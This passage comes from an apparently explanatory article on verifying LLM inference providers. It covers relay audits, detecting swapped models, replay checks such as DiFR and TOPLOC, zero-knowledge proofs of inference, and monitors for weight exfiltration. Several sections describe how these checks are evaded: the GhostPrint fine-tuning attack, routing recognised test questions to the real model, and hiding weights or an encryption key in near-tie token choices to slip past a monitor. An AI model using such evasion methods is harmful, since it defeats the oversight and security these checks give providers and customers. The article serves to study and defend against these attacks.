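If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time, so the evidence that cheap relays are worse is suggestive but weak. The sample also wasn't random, and Wu and colleagues enlarged it after seeing early results. Some individual results were much clearer, such as those for two low-price relays that answered about 41% of the Claude Opus 5 questions correctly, while the official service answered at least 99%.

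A low score doesn't identify the model behind the relay. One relay that charged the official price was flagged in both rounds, but it had apparently given the model a coding program's instructions, which could also have lowered its score. Another relay's flag disappeared when the researchers stopped counting refusals as wrong answers.

They repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 of the 36 combinations of relay and model. Nine were flagged in both rounds, five only in the first, two only in the second and 19 in neither. One relay that had matched the official GPT-6 Astra in the first round scored 25 percentage points lower in the second. Some of its answers stated that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, while other answers to the same question were correct. That would fit a relay that sends part of its traffic to an older model. But the researchers didn't run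 the official service against itself over the same interval, so they can't tell how many flags would have changed even if the relays had stayed the same.

**Tool calls.** Some of the requests declared a tool and told the model not to use it. Four relays returned 30 calls to that tool anyway, 24 of them from one relay. A fifth returned two web-search calls although the request had offered no tools. The official interfaces returned no such calls, and neither did any relay in the second round. The records don't show whether the relays changed the request, changed the answer or passed on a fault from elsewhere. The researchers executed none of the calls and recommend that a user's program reject any call the user has forbidden.

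**Billed tokens.** Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official interface for identical requests. For one question to GPT-6 Astra, the official count was 36, while three relays reported about 4,400. Most of the extra tokens were cached input, which suggests a long hidden system prompt, though a relay could also have inflated the count. At the six relays where the researchers could check their account balance, the charges matched the reported tokens and listed prices. One of those six was also among the five that reported extra tokens, so its customers paid for them and could not have discovered this by checking the bill against the price list alone. Cached input made up about 29% of what that relay charged for GPT-6 Astra in the second round.

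**Injected code.** The researchers also requested code and installation instructions and searched the answers for suspicious packages, commands and web addresses. They reviewed every answer their software flagged and confirmed no injection in 3,332 responses.

This result is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that about 2% of the routers in their mostly free sample were malicious. If 2% of all relays injected code, about two thirds of random samples of 20 would contain none that did. Wu and colleagues also sent separate, harmless requests with no secrets, which might never set off an attack aimed at working agents. Their result is reassuring about ordinary requests to these 20 services but is weak evidence of what a relay would do to an agent that can run commands.

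### When only some requests go to another model

A provider that swaps every request is much easier to detect than one that swaps a few. Suppose the real model answers 90% of a set of questions correctly and the substitute 50%. A user who wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at 5% significance, needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

questions on each side. Here $p_1$ is the accuracy of the real model, $p_2$ is the accuracy of the service, and $\bar{p}$ is the average of the two. The value 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% power.

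If the provider swaps everything, $p_2$ is 0.5 and $\bar{p}$ is 0.7:

$$n = \frac{2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 \times 7.84}{0.4^2} \approx 21$$

If it swaps one request in ten, the service's accuracy is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.86$, and $\bar{p}$ is 0.88:

$$n = \frac{2 \times 0.88 \times 0.12 \times 7.84}{0.04^2} \approx 1{,}035$$

| Share of requests swapped | Accuracy of the service | Questions needed on each side |
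|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 21 |
| 50% | 70% | 63 |
| 25% | 80% | 200 |
| 10% | 86% | 1,035 |
| 5% | 88% | 3,838 |

The gap in accuracy is proportional to the share of swapped requests, so the number of questions needed to detect it grows roughly with the inverse square of that share. The formula assumes independent answers. Asking one question five times gives less information than asking five different questions, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

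Questions that better separate the two models reduce the number of answers needed. If the real model answered 99.2% of them correctly and the substitute none, about 90 answers on each side would reveal a 10% swap. Wu and colleagues came close to this in simulations that mixed stored answers from official models and cheaper ones. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced 10% of Claude Opus 5's answers, their test detected the swap in 94% of simulations using 125 answers. But when GPT-6 Luna replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers, the test detected the swap only 4% of the time. Luna is a closer match, and its knowledge extends later than Astra's. These figures are probably optimistic, since Wu and colleagues chose the questions using the same substitute answers.

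Fang and colleagues simulated a relay that sends each batch of up to ten questions entirely to one of two models. With two rounds of questions, they detected the substitution 95% of the time once 15 to 34% of requests went to a budget model, depending on the pair. For substitutes closer in quality, the share had to reach 22 to 55%. A provider that accepts a small saving by substituting few requests can therefore avoid most one-off tests, but a user who keeps testing can collect enough answers to detect the substitution.

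### Evading the tests

These calculations assume that the provider treats test questions like any others. A provider that recognizes them can send them to the real model and everything else to the cheaper one. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) describes fingerprint questions made of random-looking strings of tokens, which a provider can easily filter out by measuring how improbable the text is, with little effect on ordinary customers.

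Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, measured how well recognition works by training a small classifier on past test questions and using it to send suspected tests to the stronger model. In one case, this raised a weak model's pass rate against LLMmap, which uses a short list of special questions, from 4% to 70%. It helped much less against the MMD test and not at all against a classifier of writing style, because both use ordinary conversation.

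Fang and colleagues try to make their questions hard to recognize. An auditor can generate a fresh set in private and have another model rewrite the questions as casual requests. With the rewritten questions, they detected every substitution they tried. Detection still isn't guaranteed if the provider can recognize the questions perfectly. An auditor can make recognition harder by choosing questions from the user's own work. A provider that answers such questions with the real model loses the savings from substitution on that user.

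The June 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues also shows that a provider can cheat without recognizing any test. Their attack, GhostPrint, fine-tunes a cheap model to answer like the expensive one:

1. The provider collects the expensive model's answers to the kind of questions the test uses and fine-tunes the cheap model to reproduce them.
2. The cheap model writes several answers to each question, and the provider's own version of the test picks the one that looks most like the expensive model's.
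3. The provider fine-tunes the cheap model on the selected answers.

The fine-tuning takes little compute because it changes only a small add-on to the weights. The table gives the percentage of tests that accepted the cheap model as the expensive one, before and after the attack.

| Cheap model posing as expensive model | LLMmap | Writing-style classifier | MMD test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B as Gemma 7B | 12 → 95 | 7 → 59 | 7 → 23 |
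| Qwen2 1.5B as Qwen2 7B | 4 → 76 | 7 → 71 | 33 → 40 |
| Phi-3 mini as Phi-3 medium | 6 → 80 | 29 → 64 | 43 → 60 |

The MMD test resisted the attack best, though in this setting it accepted many of the cheap models even when they were unaltered. The attack was also weaker when the two models came from different families. A Gemma model presented as Qwen2 never passed LLMmap and passed the MMD test a third of the time, although it fooled the writing-style classifier 95% of the time. Zhang and colleagues tested only small, older models, so it is unknown how well the attack would work with a model like Claude Opus 5.

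GhostPrint assumes that the provider knows the test's method and the kind of questions it uses, but not the exact questions, which is realistic for a published test. Zhang and colleagues prove that a small adjustment to a weaker model can't make it imitate a stronger one on every input, but can be enough to pass when the questions are simple and similar or the test is crude.

The attack also didn't make the disguised models more capable. The altered Gemma 2B scored 38% on a general knowledge test, about the same as without the attack, while Gemma 7B scored 59%. An auditor who checks whether the answers are correct, or asks for obscure facts, would therefore be more likely to notice the difference than one who looks at style. Zhang and colleagues did not try GhostPrint against Fang's questions. To pass them, the cheap model would have to learn the expensive model's answers, including its mistakes,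 about facts the provider can't list in advance.

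## Recomputing outputs to find altered inference

In replay verification, someone who holds the claimed model's weights recomputes a single answer on a machine they trust and checks whether that model could have produced it. They don't have to compare collections of answers. The method suits customers of open models, who can download the weights, and developers who want to audit their own servers.

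Rerunning a prompt and comparing the outputs doesn't work as a check for altered inference, even with random sampling turned off. GPUs round after every addition, so a sum depends on the order of its terms, and that order changes with the number of requests the GPU is handling at once. *DiFR* cites a test in which 1,000 identical runs of one prompt on a Qwen3 model gave 80 different answers. Once a single token differs, all the later text can differ too.

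The verifier therefore feeds the prompt and the provider's finished answer through the model in one pass instead of generating a new answer. This gives the logits at every position, and the verifier checks each token separately, so a disagreement at one position doesn't affect the next. The pass also takes less GPU time than the original computation, because GPUs process existing text about three to five times faster than they generate it.

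### Fixing the random seed

With random sampling, an honest provider may return any plausible token. A verifier can still check the output if it knows the seed, the starting value from which software generates its random numbers. The same seed always gives the same numbers, so the verifier can work out which token the provider should have chosen.

vLLM and many other serving programs sample with the Gumbel-max trick. The software draws a random number $g_i$ for every token $i$ from a particular bell-shaped but lopsided distribution, the Gumbel distribution. It then picks the token with the largest value of

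$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

where $\ell_i$ is the token's logit and $T$ the temperature. This gives every token exactly the probability it would have under ordinary sampling. At a temperature of 1, using log-probabilities instead of logits gives the same choice, because the two differ by the same constant for every token.

Suppose three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0 at two positions in an answer, and the temperature is 1.

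| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | |
| First position: noise | 0.10 | 0.40 | 2.60 | |
| First position: sum | 2.10 | 1.40 | 2.60 | C |
| Second position: noise | −0.30 | 0.69 | 0.20 | |
| Second position: sum | 1.70 | 1.69 | 0.20 | A |

At the first position, C has a probability of only 0.09, but the seed makes it the only correct choice. The verifier would have reason to suspect a provider that returned A, even though A is more likely. At the second position, A and B are almost tied. If rounding on the provider's machine changed their logits to 1.99 and 1.01, the sums would be 1.69 and 1.70, and an honest provider would return B. The verifier would see a gap of only 0.01 between its own choice and the provider's. If the provider had returned C, the gap would have been 1.50, far too large to be explained by a rounding error of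 this size.

### How many tokens it takes

*DiFR* uses this gap as a score and calls the method Token-DiFR. The score is zero when the tokens match, and a cap limits the influence of rare extreme values. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with that of honest runs on trusted hardware.

Machines running the unaltered model usually agreed on more than 98% of tokens. Altered models also agree on most tokens, and Qwen3-30B-A3B with its weights cut to 4 bits still chose the expected token 93% of the time. Most tokens therefore provide no evidence, so the verifier needs hundreds of them.

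The second method, Activation-DiFR, gets more information from each token by comparing activations. The provider multiplies a vector of several thousand activations by a random matrix to compress it into a few numbers, which it sends with the answer. The verifier does the same with its own activations and measures the distance between the results. Random matrices of this kind roughly preserve distances, so the comparison can reveal a different computation even when the token is the same. The provider has to modify its software, but the two sides don't need to share a sampling seed.

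The table shows how well each method separated the 4-bit model from honest runs. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column includes only detection thresholds with a false accusation rate below 1%.

| Method | Tokens | Score, all thresholds | Score, under 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 |
| Token-DiFR | 300 | 0.9993 | 0.977 |
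| Token-DiFR | 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Activation-DiFR | 1 | 0.991 | 0.666 |
| Activation-DiFR | 2 | 0.9997 | 0.985 |
| Activation-DiFR | 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The paper's headline figures of 300 tokens and 2 tokens come from the more lenient column. Anyone planning to accuse a provider should expect to need about 1,000 tokens instead of 300, or 4 instead of 2, which is still a small amount of text.

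Subtler changes take more tokens to detect. Token-DiFR needed up to 10,000 to reliably detect an 8-bit KV cache on the same model. It missed a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the honest runs came from several kinds of GPU, because differences between the GPUs widened the range of normal behavior. When the verifier used the same GPUs and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough.

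Cheating is also harder when the verifier knows the seed. A simpler test measures how probable the provider's tokens are on average, and a provider can pass it by adjusting the temperature of a compressed model until the average matches the expected value. Token-DiFR still detected the compressed model, because adjusting the average doesn't make the individual tokens match the recomputed ones.

Few users can run the full test today, since the provider has to accept a seed and use a sampling procedure the verifier can reproduce. At temperature zero there is no sampling noise, so the verifier only has to check that the provider chose the top token each time. The researchers tested five public services for Llama 3.1 8B this way. Groq's outputs were close to those of the full-precision model, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three diverged more, but two of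 them used an older chat template, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest provider could pass this check by running the right model only when the temperature is zero.

The tests also left out speculative decoding, a common speedup technique in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. To check these outputs, the verifier would need a record of which tokens the large model had accepted.

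### What an activation fingerprint leaves out

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) fingerprinted activations before DiFR did. It takes the 128 largest values from the model's last hidden layer once every 32 tokens. It uses the largest because rounding disturbs small values most. The 128 values fit into 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for all the activations over the same 32 tokens.

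The verifier recomputes the 128 values and counts how many differ in their exponent, the part of a number that sets its rough size. It rejects the answer if more than 38 differ, or if the remaining digits are too far apart. Across different GPUs and software, honest runs had at most 28 mismatches. Hidden system prompts, including one that only told the model to praise tacos, caused at least 67, and a different model caused at least 125. Ong and colleagues warn that 8-bit precision was much harder to distinguish from normal variation.

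These fingerprints show that a text is consistent with the model, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could have a small model write the answer and then pass the finished text through the advertised model once to obtain genuine fingerprints. That pass costs perhaps a third to a fifth as much as generating the text, so the provider would still save money. Activation-DiFR has the same weakness, and its designers recommend using it together with Token-DiFR.

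*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes the use of TOPLOC in training a reasoning model on computers that the organizers didn't control. Validators checked the fingerprints up to 100 times faster than those computers had generated the text, and ran separate checks on the sampling. They could save more time by checking only a random selection of answers. Operators didn't know which answers the validators would pick and lost rewards for bad ones, so they had a reason to be honest about all of them.

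### Proofs for people without the weights

Customers of a closed model can't recompute its answers because they don't have the weights, but a zero-knowledge proof would let them check an answer. The provider publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them, much like the root that Tinfoil's Modelwrap computes for secret weights. The provider then sends each answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it from the prompt. The customer relies on cryptographic assumptions instead of trusting a chip maker.

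To build a proof, the provider rewrites the entire computation as equations between integers modulo a prime. Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and each entry of the resulting matrix is a long sum. A procedure called sumcheck checks a claim about a sum of $2^n$ terms in $n$ short rounds. In each round, the verifier's random challenge halves the number of remaining terms, and a provider that claimed a false total would almost certainly fail. For functions that aren't sums or products, the proof shows that each input appears with its output in a fixed table.

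Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that these proofs are slow to produce because they must account for every intermediate value, which takes far more memory than the model itself, and because GPUs are built for low-precision arithmetic, not arithmetic modulo a prime. *DiFR* repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer takes about 18 days. This assumes a separate 803-second proof for every token, but newer systems prove the whole answer at once.

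| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 | Under 200 KB |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 44 | 135 MB |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 53 | 4–8 MB |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick | 111 | 19 MB |

Each system ran on one GPU, but the GPUs, security levels and text lengths differ, so the table is more useful for seeing the trend than for ranking the systems. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself took. This costs 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens, which is expensive for routine use but affordable for an audit.

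Sable checks every generated token, the sampling and the point at which the answer stopped. But it only works if the provider serves a version of the model that uses whole numbers throughout. For Qwen2.5-32B, this version's top token matched the ordinary model's at 86.3% of positions. On two Qwen3 models, scores on a knowledge test and a mathematics test stayed within 1.7 points of the originals. Each proof also reveals a little about the weights. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model, so he intends them for open models.

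FlashProve, from Anthropic, hides the weights, but according to Solberg, its default setting proves only one token per request, and it doesn't check sampling. A reply that the provider cut short would pass as a complete one. So no system in the table has yet been shown to both hide a large model's weights and prove everything a customer might care about.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method, in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values but reveals only those along a path through the network. For Llama-2-7B, committing took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove the inference. The proof was larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with zkLLM's 183 kilobytes. Checking one path covers only a small part of the computation, so it gives weaker assurance than a full proof.

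### When the server is stealing the weights

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an intruder who controls the server and wants to copy the weights out of the data center, rather than a provider trying to save money. Because the data center has to let answers out, the intruder could hide pieces of the weights in the server's choices between plausible words. An accomplice with an ordinary account would collect the answers and decode them. The text would look normal, so filters that search for strange output could miss the hidden data.

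Replay can expose this, because a server that uses its word choices to send a message has to depart from the tokens the seed dictates. To measure how much an intruder could still send, Rinberg and colleagues define a game:

1. A referee draws a random string of bits, which stands for the weights, and a random seed.
2. The corrupted server sees both and writes an answer of limited length.
3. A checking rule, called the warden, examines the answer and the seed and decides whether to flag it.
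4. The accomplice reads the answer and tries to reconstruct the string.

The attacker wins only if the warden lets the answer through and the accomplice recovers every bit hidden in it. A good warden rarely flags honest answers and leaves attackers with little better chance of winning than guessing would. Decoding is harder in the version where only the server knows the seed than in the version where the accomplice also knows it.

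If the warden would accept any of $m$ tokens at some position, the attacker's choice among them carries at most $\log_2 m$ bits, whatever the encoding. Without a warden, the attacker can choose from the whole vocabulary, so a token can carry about 16 bits. A warden accepts only one token at most positions, and those positions carry no information. If 2% of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow one, as the experiments roughly suggest, the average is at most 0.02 bits per token.

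This depends on how noisy the service is, because more noise makes it easier for an intruder to alter outputs undetected. When Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same seed, the answers diverged at about 5% of the points they reached. The figure was 0.2% for a Llama model running on a machine the researchers controlled.

The warden sorts tokens into three classes. A token is safe if rounding noise could plausibly explain it. Otherwise, it is suspicious if it ranks near the top of the model's raw logits and dangerous if it doesn't. With a cutoff at the top eight, a suspicious token can carry at most 3 bits. In tests on four open models with 500 prompts, the best result was for Qwen3-30B-A3B, where an intruder could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity.

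For a model of 1 terabyte and 1,000 gigabytes of outgoing traffic a day, the calculation is

$$\frac{1{,}000\ \text{GB}}{1{,}000\ \text{GB/day}} = 1\ \text{day} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1{,}000\ \text{GB}}{0.005 \times 1{,}000\ \text{GB/day}} = 200\ \text{days}$$

In the worst case, where an intruder uses all of the traffic to carry weights, the theft would take one day. Since the intruder can use less than 0.5% of the traffic, it would take more than 200 days, and by then the stolen model might have lost much of its value. The paper writes the traffic as "1000Gb", which normally means gigabits, but the one-day figure is right only for gigabytes.

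The false-positive rate is less clear, because the abstract gives it as below $10^{-2}$, or 1%, while the list of contributions gives $10^{-2}$%, a hundred times lower. A 1% rate would wrongly mark about five honest tokens as dangerous in every 500-token answer, while the lower rate would wrongly mark about one token in every 20 such answers. Security staff could work with the lower rate, but the higher one would produce too many false alarms for them to handle.

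### What the defense takes for granted

The bound holds only under several assumptions:

- The verification server runs its code correctly and can't leak the weights itself.
- A log records every prompt, answer and seed, and nobody can alter it afterwards.
- The intruder can't predict which answers the verifier will check.
- The intruder can't influence the random numbers used for sampling.
- The weights have no other way out, such as the timing of messages.

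These requirements are demanding, because an intruder who has taken over the inference servers may well be able to reach the log too. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running the verifier in a TEE or with almost no network access. This is easier than protecting the main service in the same way, since the verifier can be slow and needs to send out very little data. They see the scheme, combined with limits on outgoing data, as a step from RAND's third security level towards the fourth.

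The paper is inconsistent about seeds. Outside attackers can choose them under its threat model, but an appendix requires that no adversary can, and the paper recommends that providers not let users set them. That recommendation conflicts with Token-DiFR, which customers can use at ordinary temperatures only if the provider lets them fix the seed. To keep users from choosing seeds while still letting them use Token-DiFR, a provider would have to make each seed by combining the customer's number with a secret of its own, then later reveal enough for the customer to check the result.

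Only a small share of answers needs to be checked. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of about 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. A large service sends hundreds of millions of answers a day, and replaying an answer takes less computation than generating it.

### Checking after every answer

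Rinberg and colleagues score individual tokens and leave the provider to decide when many small signs justify an alarm. This decision is difficult because a test with a 1% chance of a false alarm will eventually raise one if someone repeats it after every answer for months. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) proposes a monitor that avoids this problem.

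For each answer, the monitor asks whether any token differed from the expected one by more than a given margin. Small gaps are often just rounding, so it uses seven margins at once. Beforehand, the provider measures how often honest answers exceed each margin and takes a cautious upper estimate $q$. The monitor starts with an evidence score of 1 for each margin. After every answer it multiplies the score by

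$$1 + \lambda\,(A - q)$$

where $A$ is 1 if the answer exceeded the margin and 0 if it didn't. The monitor sets $\lambda$ from earlier answers only.

Suppose honest answers exceed a margin 10% of the time and $\lambda$ is 10/3. Each answer that exceeds the margin multiplies the score by 4, and any other answer multiplies it by 2/3. For an honest server the average multiplier is $0.1 \times 4 + 0.9 \times 2/3 = 1$, so the score does not grow on average. If four in ten of a compromised server's answers exceed the margin, the score reaches about 22 after ten answers and about 505 after twenty.

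The monitor averages the seven scores and raises an alarm at 200. A nonnegative score that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200. Adding another 0.5% for the chance that the honest rates were underestimated gives a total false-alarm risk of 1% over the monitor's lifetime. This guarantee assumes that the prompts, model and serving software stay the same as during calibration, and that the server was honest then. A provider that updates its software has to calibrate again.

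Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four open models, with sequences of 250 answers. Attackers who didn't know the seed always triggered the alarm, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and honest servers never did. They also tested an alarm that goes off at the first token classed as "dangerous" under the earlier three-class scheme. It missed all of these attacks and went off on at least 98% of the honest sequences. Rinberg and colleagues hadn't proposed that alarm rule, but the result shows that their token scores must be combined carefully.

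The results for Llama-3.2-3B also give a hint about the disputed false-positive rate. For that model, 98.4% of honest sequences did not set off the alarm, as expected if about 4 of the 250 test answers contained a dangerous token. At a rate of 1% per token, most of the answers would have contained one. The lower figure in the paper therefore looks closer to the truth, at least for that model and those settings.

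An attacker who knows the seed is much harder to catch, because they can limit the changes to near-ties, where honest machines also disagree, and accept a slower leak. The table shows the highest rate tested on each model.

| Model | Hidden bits per token | Sequences that triggered the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 1.7% |
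| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

The last two models route each token through a subset of their parameters. Their honest runs disagreed three to four times as often as those of the other two, which made attacks easier to hide. Four models are too few to show that this design caused the extra disagreement. At slower rates, the monitor also missed attacks on the first two models.

At 0.03 bits per token, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take nearly three years even if the attacker used all 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic, assuming four bytes per token. Sending a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or 30 answers of the length in the test. If that key decrypts a less well guarded backup of the weights, the attacker doesn't need to send the weights through the answers.
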